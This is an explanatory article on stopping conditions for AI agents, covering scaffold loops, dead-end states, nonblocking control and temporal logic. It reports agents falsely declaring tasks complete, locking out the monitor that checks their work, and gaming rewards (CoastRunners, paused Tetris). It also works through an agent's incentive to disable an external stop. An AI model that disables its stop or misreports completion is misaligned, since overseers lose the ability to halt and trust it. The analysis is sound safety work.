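# Stopping conditions that an AI agent can make impossible to meet

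## What is a termination criterion, and who controls whether it is met?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps and chooses each step in the light of what the earlier ones produced. Something has to end the work. A termination criterion is the rule for this: it specifies a fact or signal, the trigger, and the agent's run, task or deployment ends once the trigger occurs. The engineers behind Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, build the idea into their definition of a loop. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), loops are "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met", and the examples of such conditions include a merged code change and an empty queue. (The same guide also uses "triggered" for the event that starts a loop. The trigger of a termination criterion ends one.)

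Many triggers are facts that the agent can change. An agent that clears a queue may also add to it, or cut the connection through which anyone would learn that the queue is empty. Even without intending to, the agent can reach a point where nothing it does can lead to the trigger. The criterion is then permanently unsatisfiable, and the agent keeps running until something else stops it.

### Stopping, completion and sunset conditions

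A stopping condition halts a process whether or not the process has achieved anything. For example, a kitchen timer may cut the oven's power after forty minutes even if the bread is still raw. A completion condition ends a process when its goal is met, so washing up ends when no dirty plates remain, however long that takes. A sunset condition ends a permission. When a parking permit expires on 31 March, the car may still be there, but the driver no longer has the right to keep it there. Legislatures use sunset conditions in statutes that expire on a fixed date unless a further vote extends them.

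AI systems have all of these, often in combination. A user of Claude Code can tell the agent to raise a web page's score on Lighthouse, an automated quality test, to at least 90 and to give up after five tries, which combines a completion condition with a stopping condition. Sunset conditions apply to whole models. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's page of retirement dates, lists 22 January 2027 for Claude Opus 4.5. That is sixty days after the notice of 23 November 2026, the minimum the company promises. For most of its newer models, the page gives only a date before which Anthropic will not retire them. That date passed for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2026, and the model was still active in December, so its retirement depends on a decision that people at Anthropic have yet to make.

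### States, rewards and the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, has precise terms for how a task ends. At each step the agent is in a state, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it learns by adjusting this policy to collect more reward over time. For a robot in a maze, the state might be the square it stands on, the actions the four directions, and the reward −1 for every move, so that shorter routes give a higher total reward.

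Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a stream of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on is then worth

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the rewards stop after five steps, the value is about 4.1. Discounting gives an endless run a finite value, so a learning algorithm can compare running forever with finishing.

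An episode is one run from start to end, and a terminal state is a state that ends the episode when the agent reaches it. Theorists model it as a state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement-learning environments, distinguishes termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached, from truncation, which happens when a time limit ends the episode. A learning algorithm counts all reward after a terminal state as zero, but after a truncation it uses an estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to earn.

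In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) distinguish time limits that are part of the task, as in a timed game, from those used only in training, where the designer periodically interrupts the agent just to give it varied experience. They argue that when the limit is part of the task, the agent's input should include the remaining time, because otherwise two situations that look identical to the agent can have quite different futures. The agent cannot delay either kind of limit, but it may never reach a terminal state, because that depends on its own actions.

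### How a scaffold runs a language model

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. The ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, queries the model repeatedly, runs its tools and decides whether to continue. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a request for a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a message to the user. After a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model replies with a message to the user.

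Reinforcement learning terms apply loosely to an AI agent. The state is the prompt so far plus the condition of the files and services the tools can reach, each tool call is an action, and the model supplies the policy.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a short run. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one source file. The model requests a test run, which returns three failures. It reads the source file and the tests, edits the source, and requests another test run, in which all three tests pass. Its next reply contains text and no tool call, and the loop ends.

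The scaffold in this example checks only whether the reply contains a tool call. The test results don't directly affect when the loop ends. If the model had replied with plain text after the first test run, the loop would have ended with three failures. Bolin notes that the closing message may be a question to the user instead of an answer. Developers can make the rule stricter. In Claude Code's goal mode, as Anthropic describes it, a separate model (the evaluator) judges whether the completion condition holds each time the agent tries to stop, and sends the agent back to work if it does not. Developers can also cap the number of turns or the money spent, but both caps are off by default in Anthropic's development kit.

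### Who can move the trigger

A trigger is insulated if its value does not depend, directly or indirectly, on what the agent does. A clock is the clearest example. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction formally. It divides the state of a system into an exogenous part, which the agent's actions cannot influence, and an endogenous part, which they can. Both parts affect what happens next.

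At the other extreme, the trigger is the agent's output, such as the message "done", which the agent can produce at any moment, truthfully or not. Most of the interesting triggers fall in between, and the agent only partly controls them. Its actions affect how many tickets are in the queue, whether the test suite passes and what the user thinks of the service, but customers also open tickets, colleagues rewrite tests and users form their own opinions.

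Real software mixes these kinds of condition. *Termination*, a page in Microsoft's documentation for the agent framework AutoGen, warns that "a run can go on forever" and lists eleven ready-made conditions, which are grouped below.

| Trigger | Ready-made conditions | What the agents can do |
|---|---|---|
| A clock | Time limit | Nothing |
| A signal from outside the run | Stop button or other external command | Affect the reasons for sending it |
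| The agents' own output | Set word, stop message, text message, named function call, request to hand over | Produce it or withhold it |
| A running count | Messages, tokens (units of text) | Raise it quickly or slowly |
| The developer's choice | Reply from a named agent, custom function over the messages | Depends on the choice |

Developers can join these conditions with "or" and "and". A team that stops after ten messages *or* on the word "APPROVE" will stop, provided the agents keep replying. If the developer writes *and* instead, the agents can prolong the run indefinitely by never writing the word. Even the simple conditions in the table depend partly on the agents. The token limit works only if the agents report their token use in their messages, and a team checks its conditions only after an agent has responded, so it can't check the time limit while it waits for a reply.

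An insulated fact can reach the scaffold through a channel that the agent affects. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure* gives an example from stock-keeping. Customer demand is exogenous, but the shop observes only its sales, which equal demand or the stock on the shelf, whichever is smaller. Suppose an ordering agent must stop once sales show that demand has passed a hundred units a day. As long as it stocks only eighty, sales cannot exceed eighty, so the signal cannot appear even if demand is above a hundred.

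An agent can influence whether a termination criterion is met even when someone else makes the decision. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies "exogenous termination", in which an external observer interrupts the episode. For example, a person might interrupt a self-driving car out of discomfort. The person makes the decision, but the discomfort comes at least partly from the driving. The paper's algorithm estimates how likely an interruption is and accounts for this when learning how to act.

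A check can be rigorous without being insulated from the agent. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) ranks five ways of verifying that an agent has finished, from highest to lowest: deterministic tests, written rules, delayed results from the field, a model as judge, and a human checkpoint. Of fifty published loops that Macedo classified by hand, half relied mainly on a deterministic test and 22% on a model's judgement. The ranking makes sense as a measure of how objective and automatic a check is, but not of how well it is protected from the agent. An agent with write access to the folder containing a deterministic test can make that test easier or harder to pass, while a human checkpoint, though ranked last, may be much harder for the agent to interfere with.

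### Too early, or never

A termination criterion can fail by letting an agent stop too early or run too long. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions are satisfied. This error was common in *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, where 75.0% of the failed runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ended with the agent declaring the task complete when it did not pass verification. Other failed runs in the benchmark used up their budget.

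The opposite error, a run that goes on too long, has several forms that look similar from outside. In one, the agent completes the task but does not stop. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured this by placing models in simulated houses, where they received only camera images and no confirmation that an action had worked. Each run had to end with a report on the state of the task, and the researchers scored the house and the report separately. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the required state in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. When a correct report was also required, their scores fell to 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL often reached the goal and then kept acting until its steps ran out, although it could have ended the run by reporting.

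Other runs can end, but nothing forces them to. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective bound. In one of its examples, code keeps querying a model as long as the model's replies request tools. The loop might run for a very long time, but the model could end it at any turn by replying without a tool request. *DIG to Heal* (2026) describes deadlock, in which work remains but every active agent in a team waits indefinitely. Here too, one agent could presumably restart the work by changing its behaviour.

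A permanently unsatisfiable criterion is a harder failure than any of these. The trigger has not occurred, and nothing the agent does can now bring it about, even with more time or a better model. The agent is in a dead end, which can be formally tested for by examining the states it can still reach.

Practitioners' lists of the ways a run can end cover such runs but don't distinguish them from other failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a production loop five exits: reaching the goal, a cap on iterations (typically 20 to 50), an exhausted budget, a detector for lack of progress, and a fatal error. Only reaching the goal counts as success. Macedo likewise separates success from runs that had nothing to do or that ended blocked, stalled or exhausted. A run in a dead end will probably finish as stalled or exhausted if the developer has set a hard bound, a limit that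 code outside the agent enforces. The operator then knows that the run failed, but not whether it would have succeeded with a few more hours.

### An invented example: the support queue

Suppose a company tells an AI agent on its customer-support desk to keep working until a monitor reports that the ticket queue is empty. The monitor is a small program that logs in to the ticket system every minute with its own credentials, counts the open tickets and reports "empty" if there are none. If it cannot log in, it reports nothing. The agent can resolve tickets, send bulk messages to customers and change the monitor's credentials.

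The shift begins with forty open tickets, and each one the agent resolves brings the trigger, an empty queue, closer. Several complaints concern the same outage, so the agent writes to all 2,000 customers to explain it. Three per cent reply, and each reply opens a ticket, adding sixty to the queue. The trigger is now further away, but the agent can still reach it by answering those tickets and writing to nobody else. If it sends another bulk message whenever the queue gets short, the queue may never empty, even though the agent could stop sending them at any point and clear it.

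Then a ticket arrives about a leaked password. The agent replaces the ticket system's credentials, as a careful human colleague might, but the monitor still has the old ones and can no longer log in. The agent resolves every remaining ticket, and the monitor sends no report. Whether the agent can still meet the stopping condition depends on details such as whether it has permission to give the monitor the new credentials or restore the old ones.

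The monitor reports nothing after a failed login, which is a reasonable design and follows Macedo's principle that an error never counts as success. If a failed login counted as an empty queue, a single network fault at nine in the morning would end the shift with forty customers waiting. But if the agent has no way to repair the connection, the monitor will never report an empty queue. Because the agent was instructed to work until it does, the agent can run forever with no tickets left to answer and still be following its instruction.

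## How can one action make a stopping condition impossible to meet?

The agent on the support desk may have lost its only way to end the shift when it replaced the ticket system's credentials. A short calculation can show whether it did, given a list of the system's possible states and where each available action can lead from each state.

### Working backwards from the trigger

Let T be the set of states in which the trigger holds. A termination criterion is permanently unsatisfiable in a state if, whatever policy the agent follows from there, the probability of ever reaching T is zero. Such a state is a dead end. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, use the same definition for automated planning. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model made of states, actions, probabilities and costs or rewards.)

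If the number of states is finite, working backwards finds all the dead ends:

1. Start with the states in T.
2. Add every state where at least one action has some chance of leading into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The agent can never reach the trigger from any of the remaining states. A state added in round three has a three-step route to the trigger, and each step has some chance of working. A state that was never added has no action that leads into the set, so the agent stays outside whatever it does. This depends only on which probabilities are zero. A trigger-disabling action is one that can take the agent from inside the finished set to outside it.

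We can apply this to a simplified support desk with six states, where the queue holds 0, 1 or 2 tickets and the monitor is either connected or locked out. The agent can close a ticket, send a bulk message whose replies refill the queue to two tickets, or replace the credentials, which locks the monitor out. The trigger is the monitor's report of an empty queue, so T contains only the state with no tickets and the monitor connected.

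Round one adds the state with one ticket and a connected monitor, because closing that ticket leads to T. Round two adds the state with two tickets and a connected monitor. Round three adds nothing, because none of the agent's actions reconnects the monitor. The three locked-out states, including the one with no tickets left, are therefore dead ends. If the agent also had permission to give the monitor its new credentials, none of them would be a dead end.

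| Open tickets | Monitor | Joins the set if the agent cannot reconnect the monitor | Joins the set if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Connected | At the start | At the start |
| 1 | Connected | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| 2 | Connected | Round 2 | Round 2 |
| 0 | Locked out | Never | Round 1 |
| 1 | Locked out | Never | Round 2 |
| 2 | Locked out | Never | Round 3 |

With that one extra permission, there are no dead ends, and replacing the credentials adds two steps for the agent. Without the permission, replacing them disables the trigger. Sending a bulk message never disables it, because at worst the message moves the agent from one open ticket back to two, and both states are in the set.

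The answer depends on the list of states and actions being accurate. Suppose an administrator has a 1% chance each day of noticing that the monitor is silent and repairing its login. Then the agent can get from a locked-out state to the trigger by clearing the queue and waiting, so the locked-out states are no longer dead ends, although the wait will average a hundred days. Or suppose that replacing the credentials is the only way to close the ticket about the leaked password. Then the agent can't empty the queue without locking the monitor out, so the dead end began when the customer's ticket arrived, before the agent had acted.

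### Unreachable, avoided or delayed

An agent that sends a bulk message whenever the queue gets short can run forever without entering a dead end. In the six-state version, its queue alternates between one and two tickets, and the agent is always within two steps of finishing but never finishes.

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, uses separate terms for the two situations. A state is a dead end *for a policy* if that policy never finishes from it, and simply a dead end if no policy ever finishes from it. Otsubo finds the dead ends by computing the highest achievable probability of finishing from each state and selecting the states where it is zero. If the lowest probability is zero, Otsubo calls the state an attention state, meaning that at least one policy never finishes from it. On the support desk, both states with open tickets and a connected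 monitor are attention states.

Delaying the stop is milder than making it impossible, because the agent still finishes. Bulk messages can cause delay, and so can chance. Suppose that whenever the agent closes the last ticket, there is a 90% chance that two more arrive before the monitor's next check. An agent that only closes tickets will then need an average of twenty steps to finish from two tickets, instead of two. It will still finish with probability 1. With one or two tickets open, it has at least a 10% chance of finishing within two steps, so the chance that it is still running after a hundred steps is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and this bound approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

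This argument underlies the concept of a proper policy in stochastic shortest-path problems, where an agent looks for the best way to a goal and its actions have uncertain results. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, takes the definition from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis: a policy is proper if, for some number m, it has a positive chance of reaching the terminal state within m steps from every state. Such a policy eventually reaches the terminal state with probability 1. The definition is demanding because a single dead end anywhere means that no policy is proper. Kolobov and colleagues relax it by requiring only a policy that succeeds from the known starting state. A problem with such a policy may still contain dead ends, but the agent can avoid them all.

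Sometimes an agent can't avoid the risk of making its stopping condition impossible to meet. Suppose that closing any ticket requires restarting the ticket system, and that each restart has a 5% chance of permanently locking out the monitor. The backward calculation still counts the state with two tickets as one from which the agent can finish, but its chance of finishing is at most 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Kolobov and colleagues call such dead ends unavoidable. Here, every policy has at least about a 10% chance of reaching one. Checking only whether the trigger is reachable would miss this risk.

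Nor does a trigger that is always reachable guarantee an end. Hansen repeats a tiny example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis in which the agent has two actions: finish, at a cost of 2, or stay where it is, at a cost of 1. Staying forever is an improper policy, even though the goal is always one action away. (Whether a learning agent would choose it depends on how its designer discounts later costs.)

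### Nonblocking systems

Control engineers met the same problem in automated factories. In supervisory control theory, events move a plant, such as a production line, from one state to another. A supervisor can forbid some events, called controllable, but not others. The designer marks the states that count as a completed task. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with a coffee machine in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*. The supervisor can forbid grinding, brewing and pouring, but it can't stop a customer from pressing the button. The marked state is the idle machine, and pouring returns the machine to that state. A supervisor that never allowed pouring would prevent good cups of coffee as well as bad ones.

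The theory excludes such supervisors by requiring the controlled system to be nonblocking, which means that from every state it can reach, some path leads to a marked state. A system can block through deadlock, where no further event is possible, or through livelock, where events continue within a group of states that has no marked state and no exit. The support desk with a locked-out monitor is in livelock, because the agent can close tickets, send bulk messages and close the replies, but can only move among the same three states.

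Logicians write the nonblocking property as a formula:

AG EF trigger

AG means "on all paths, at every point", and EF means "there is a path on which, eventually". AG EF trigger therefore requires that the trigger be reachable from every reachable state. Logicians call this a branching-time formula because it is about the different futures open at each point. The stronger formula AF trigger requires the trigger to occur eventually on every path. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (Claessen, Kilhamn and colleagues, 2017) similarly distinguishes a nonblocking system, which *can* reach a marked state, from a live one, which *will* keep returning to one. If the agent can reconnect the monitor, the six-state support desk satisfies AG EF trigger but not AF trigger, since the agent could still send bulk messages forever.

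The two requirements also differ in how easily a designer can enforce them. Ehlers and colleagues prove that if any strategy guarantees AG EF for a simple condition, there is a single most permissive one, which forbids only the moves it must. For AF there may be none. In their example, a system can go back and forth between two states before it reaches its goal. A strategy can allow any fixed number of these detours and still guarantee arrival, so another strategy could always allow one more. But a strategy that allows unlimited detours doesn't guarantee arrival. A designer can therefore calculate which moves to forbid to rule out dead ends, but may have to choose a somewhat arbitrary cut-off to rule out endless delay.

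Their proof includes a second backward calculation, for systems in which other parties also act. It starts with the set of dead ends and keeps adding every state where another party's move could lead into the set, and every state where all the agent's own moves do. Suppose the agent can report a leaked password to a security team, which may then replace the credentials and lock out the monitor. After the report, the trigger is still reachable because the team might do nothing, but the agent no longer controls whether it stays reachable. An agent that has to be sure of keeping its trigger reachable must therefore stop before sending the report, though withholding it may be a bad idea for other reasons.

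### Five ways to disable a trigger

An agent can destroy what the condition refers to. For example, an agent might have to move a photo archive to a new server and run until every copy matches its original. Halfway through, it could delete the originals to free disk space. If the comparison program treats a missing original as a mismatch, the condition can never hold. If the program skips missing files instead, the run ends early with nothing checked.

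An agent can create work as fast as it finishes it. Sending bulk messages does this, but the agent can stop sending them. The effect is permanent if the agent sets up a source of work that it can't switch off, such as a scheduled job that opens a new ticket every minute when the agent needs a full minute to close one. If tickets instead arrive at random, averaging 120 an hour, and the agent can close only 100, then by a standard result from queueing theory the chance that a queue of forty ever empties is (100/120)⁴⁰, or about 0.07%. This isn't a dead end by the exact definition, but an operator would be wise to treat it as one.

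An action can cut off the sensor needed to meet the condition without affecting what the sensor measures. The monitor without a login is one example. Another is a cooling system that must run until a thermometer reads below five degrees. If the controller saves power by switching off the thermometer's circuit, and only a technician can switch it back on, the cooling may keep running for weeks after the room is cold enough. This is probably the easiest of the five mechanisms to overlook, because the agent may have achieved everything it was supposed to.

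Some stopping conditions depend on a resource that the agent can use only once. Suppose a release agent is meant to stop once it has published version 2.0, signed with a single-use key, but it uses the key on a trial release. It can no longer sign version 2.0, so it can't meet the condition.

Finally, a condition may depend on what the agent has done in the past. "Stop when the tests pass and you have never changed any other file" becomes impossible to meet once the agent changes another file, even if it then undoes the change. If the condition is instead "Stop when the tests pass and no other file differs from the original", the agent can recover by restoring the file. For the backward calculation, the state must record whether the agent has ever changed another file. No action resets that record, so every state in which the agent has done so is a dead end.

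Research on runtime monitoring, in which a program checks a running system against a logical formula, has precise terms for such conditions. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) notes that a safety requirement is settled as soon as the system violates it, and an eventuality as soon as the required event occurs. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) gives a monitor four possible verdicts: the run so far satisfies or violates the formula, either temporarily or permanently. A violation is permanent if no continuation of the run can repair it.

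"No continuation" here covers even continuations that the real system could never produce. A monitor that sees only the support desk's log will never declare "the queue monitor eventually reports empty" permanently violated, because the next line could always contain that report. Ruling this out would require information from outside the log, namely that the login is gone and the agent can't restore it. For the stray edit, the log alone is enough to establish a permanent violation.

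One way to supply the missing knowledge is to write the system's rules into the formula. Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*, describe an agent that watches a stream of concert tickets and always keeps the cheapest one so far. The condition is that it ends up with one particular ticket, priced at 100 euros. Once the agent has kept a ticket that costs less, the condition can no longer be met, because the agent will never switch back to a more expensive one. Their monitor reports the failure immediately, whereas one that checked only the run so far would report it at the end. Even simple arithmetic can make the general problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, so Gianola and colleagues identify restricted classes of conditions for which their method is certain to give an answer.

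### Satisfying a rule by making its condition false

The rule "If the monitor reports an empty queue, shut down" is an implication, which in logic is true whenever its first half is false. An agent whose monitor never reports an empty queue therefore satisfies the rule without shutting down.

Researchers in reactive synthesis know this problem well. Their programs construct a controller automatically from a specification, typically of the form

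assumptions → guarantees

where the assumptions describe how the environment behaves and the guarantees describe what the controller must achieve. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare the controller to a football coach who promises to win provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player shortly before the end.

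Their technical example is a system that must grant each request in the next time step. The specification assumes that the environment will make infinitely many requests but never repeat one before it has received a grant. If the system never grants anything, the environment can't make a second request, so the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied. A stricter reading of the arrow rules this out by requiring the system to keep its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its own step-by-step assumptions. But Bloem and colleagues show that the system can still satisfy the specification this way if the guarantee says that a grant must come "eventually" instead of "in the next step", because there is then no particular step at which the system has violated the guarantee.

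Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, tested the tool slugs on a six-cell maze in which a robot and a moving obstacle each have two corners to visit again and again. (GR(1) is a widely used class of specifications whose assumptions and guarantees state what must always hold or must happen infinitely often.) The robot had to keep visiting its corners only under the assumption that the obstacle kept visiting its own. In the strategy slugs returned, the robot waits for the obstacle to leave its lower corner, then moves into that corner and stays there forever. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the middle passage instead. Either way, the obstacle can't keep visiting both its corners, so the assumption fails and the robot meets its specification without making its own visits.

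Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement, which they call non-conflictingness, that after any finite stretch of play the environment must still have some way to fulfil its assumptions. They note that this is the AG EF formula again, with the environment's goals in place of the trigger. The requirement applies to the system as it behaves under the chosen strategy, so it rules out not only dead ends but also the parked robot, which could physically move at any time but whose strategy is never to do so. An agent with a fixed policy of sending a bulk message whenever one ticket remains would fail for the same reason, since nothing anyone else did could then empty the queue.

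The standard algorithm can't enforce this because it counts a position as winning if the system can either force its way to its own goal or keep the environment away from the environment's goal forever. The new algorithm adds an inner loop that works backwards from the system's goal, much like the calculation for the support desk, and admits a position only if some path leads from it to that goal. This loop alone doesn't always ensure non-conflictingness. If the system could meet its guarantees while the environment's goals went unvisited, the designer has to add those goals to the guarantees. The idea comes from supervisory control, and *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) later connected the two fields more closely.

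In the original version of the maze, the standard algorithm blocked the obstacle at every size that Majumdar and colleagues tried. With three columns and twenty rows, it took 21 seconds to find a blocking strategy with 64 states. The new algorithm behaved better, but it took 201 seconds and its strategy had 5,799 states. Most of the difference in size arises because blocking is so simple. When the researchers made blocking impossible by letting the obstacle jump over the robot, the standard algorithm's strategy had 3,926 states and the new algorithm's had 6,000.

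Non-conflictingness guarantees only that some way to meet the condition remains open, and the environment may be unable to use it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that has to return to its lower corner to recharge before it can go up. If the robot's strategy leaves only the direct route free, the requirement is formally met but the obstacle is still stuck. Similarly, a support agent could keep its trigger formally reachable by relying on an administrator who has left the company to repair the monitor.

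The run alone is also not enough to determine whether it satisfies the requirement. Majumdar and colleagues draw two systems that can both cycle through the same three states forever. The two runs produce identical logs, but one system has an exit to the goal available on every cycle and the other has no exit.

Another approach is to choose assumptions that the system can't falsify. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) requires that the environment be able to fulfil an assumption whatever the system does. A clock passes this test. A trigger that the agent can delay but not prevent can also pass, even though it isn't insulated. Bloem and colleagues consider this kind of condition rather strong, and many useful triggers, including an empty ticket queue, would fail it.

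Chatterjee and colleagues also show what can go wrong when a designer picks an assumption for convenience. In their example, a system must eventually grant every request but must not grant anything in the step after a "cancel" signal. No system can do this if the environment sends "cancel" at every step. Assuming that "cancel" never arrives makes the requirement possible to meet, but the resulting system ignores the signal.

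### Weak and strong "until"

"Keep working until the queue is empty" can mean two things, and they differ exactly when the queue never empties. Temporal logic has a separate operator for each:

- *work* U *empty* (strong until): the queue must become empty at some point, and the agent works at every step before that.
- *work* W *empty* (weak until): the agent works at every step until the queue is empty, or forever if it never is.

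Everyday English uses both the weak and the strong reading of "until". "Stay in the car until I get back" is weak, because a child who stays in the car has obeyed even if the parent never returns. "Keep calling until you reach her" is closer to strong, because the purpose is to reach her. The weak reading permits the support agent to run forever after it locks the monitor out. Under the strong reading, an agent that disables its trigger has broken the rule and can do nothing afterwards to satisfy it.

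The two readings also produce different reports. If a hard bound ends the shift before the trigger occurs, weak until is satisfied, but strong until is violated under the definition that Gianola and colleagues use for finite runs, because no step of the run contains the trigger. A dashboard built on the weak version would therefore show the agent as compliant all night, whether the queue was long, the monitor was broken or the agent was sending bulk messages to keep itself busy.

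Neither operator requires the agent to stop. Both constrain only what happens before the trigger, so an agent that kept working after the queue emptied would satisfy either one. The instruction to halt has to be a separate rule. The strong version isn't always safer, because it makes the occurrence of the trigger part of the agent's task. This creates a control incentive, meaning that the agent's objective gives it a reason to influence the trigger. The incentive helps if it leads the agent to check that the monitor still has a working login before replacing any credentials. But the agent could also bring about the trigger by closing forty tickets without answering them.

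## When does a learning agent never finish?

An agent that can meet its stopping condition may still have no incentive to do so. In reinforcement learning, that incentive has to come from reward, and a small mistake in setting the rewards can make running forever the highest-reward option. An agent that has the incentive can still fail to finish when its stopping rule relies on evidence it collects itself.

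### When running pays more than finishing

Suppose an agent earns a reward r for every step it runs and a single bonus B when it finishes, after which it earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ, running forever is worth r/(1 − γ), so never finishing is better whenever

B < r/(1 − γ)

With a reward of r = 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, running forever is worth 100, and a bonus of 50 for finishing is too small to make the agent stop. Running for n steps and then finishing is worth 100 − 50 × 0.99ⁿ, which is about 55 for ten steps and 82 for a hundred, and keeps rising with n. However long the agent has already run, it does better by running longer. With a bonus of 150, every step of delay loses value, so the agent finishes at once.

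The discount factor matters as much as the bonus. At γ = 0.9, running forever is worth only 10, so a bonus of 50 is more than enough to make the agent finish. Above γ = 0.98, running forever is worth more than the bonus, so the agent never finishes. A designer who raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.99 to make the agent plan further ahead will therefore keep it from ever finishing, without changing the rewards.

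A penalty per step has the opposite effect. Suppose a maze robot loses 1 point for every move, is sixty moves from the exit, and gains 50 points for getting out. At γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties total about 45.3 and the discounted bonus is about 27.4, so the trip has a value of about −17.9. If the robot is next to an open stairwell and a fall also ends the episode, falling is the better choice because it takes one move and loses only 1 point. The bonus would have to exceed about 81 points for the robot to head for the exit.

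Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, note both effects in video games. A reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough to get a high score in Breakout, because longer games bring more points. With negative rewards, the agent tries to end the episode as fast as it can. Discounting also determines what the agent does in the earlier example, where it can finish with a penalty of 2 or stay where it is with a penalty of 1 per step. The total discounted penalty for staying forever is 1/(1 − γ), so the agent finishes if γ is above 0.5.

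### What disabling a stop is worth

Now suppose that after each step there is a 1% chance that someone outside halts the agent, which then earns nothing more. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, running is worth

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25

If the agent can disable the stop, running is worth 100 again, so disabling it is worth up to 49.75. If disabling takes one step without reward, and the stop can still come during that step, the gain falls to about 47.8.

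The gain also depends on what else the agent could do. With a finishing bonus of 50, it works out as follows:

| Chance of a stop per step | Finish now | Run until stopped | Disable the stop, then run | Gain over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 91.0 | 100 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 50 | 50.25 | 100 | 49.75 |
| 2% | 50 | 33.6 | 100 | 50 |
| 5% | 50 | 16.8 | 100 | 50 |

At stop rates of 2% and above, an agent that can't reach the stop finishes because running has become too risky, but an agent that can reach it disables it and never finishes. A designer who tests the agent only with the stop out of reach would see good behaviour and miss the problem. A bonus above 100 removes the gain from disabling the stop at every stop rate, since the agent then finishes immediately whether or not anyone might halt it.

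### A boat, a paused game and an endless rally

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of an agent that never finishes, a boat trained to play the racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course, though most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

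The inequality above applies here, with r coming from the lagoon. But OpenAI's description doesn't suggest that the finish line was out of reach. The boat had entered the lagoon and could presumably have left it, so it was not in a dead end, even though its policy never finished.

The Tetris case is older and involves no reinforcement learning. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, built a program that plays Nintendo games. From a short recording of a human player, the program identifies which bytes in the console's memory tend to go up, and it treats a rise in them as progress. It then searches in an emulator, a software copy of the console, for the sequences of button presses that make the most progress.

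The program played Tetris very badly. It completed no lines, perhaps because placing a piece immediately earns a few points, which rewards stacking pieces as quickly as possible. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused. Murphy's account of another game, Bubble Bobble, suggests that this happened because some memory locations, such as the position in the music, keep advancing during a pause, so the program probably scores pausing as modest progress. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames (some 17 seconds) until its search happened to find a good way to continue, then resumed play and killed three monsters. In Tetris, the search presumably never found a good way to continue.

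Here too the game could still have ended, since unpausing would have brought up the game over screen within seconds. Murphy did not feel good about banning the pause button outright and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead.

Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments without using any game scores. An agent was rewarded only for surprise, so its reward was higher when a model it was training predicted the next observation badly. They also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it can leak information about the real score. Death then only sent the agent back to the start of the game. The agents still avoided dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so returning there brought little reward. In Breakout, for instance, losing the last life restores the familiar wall of bricks.

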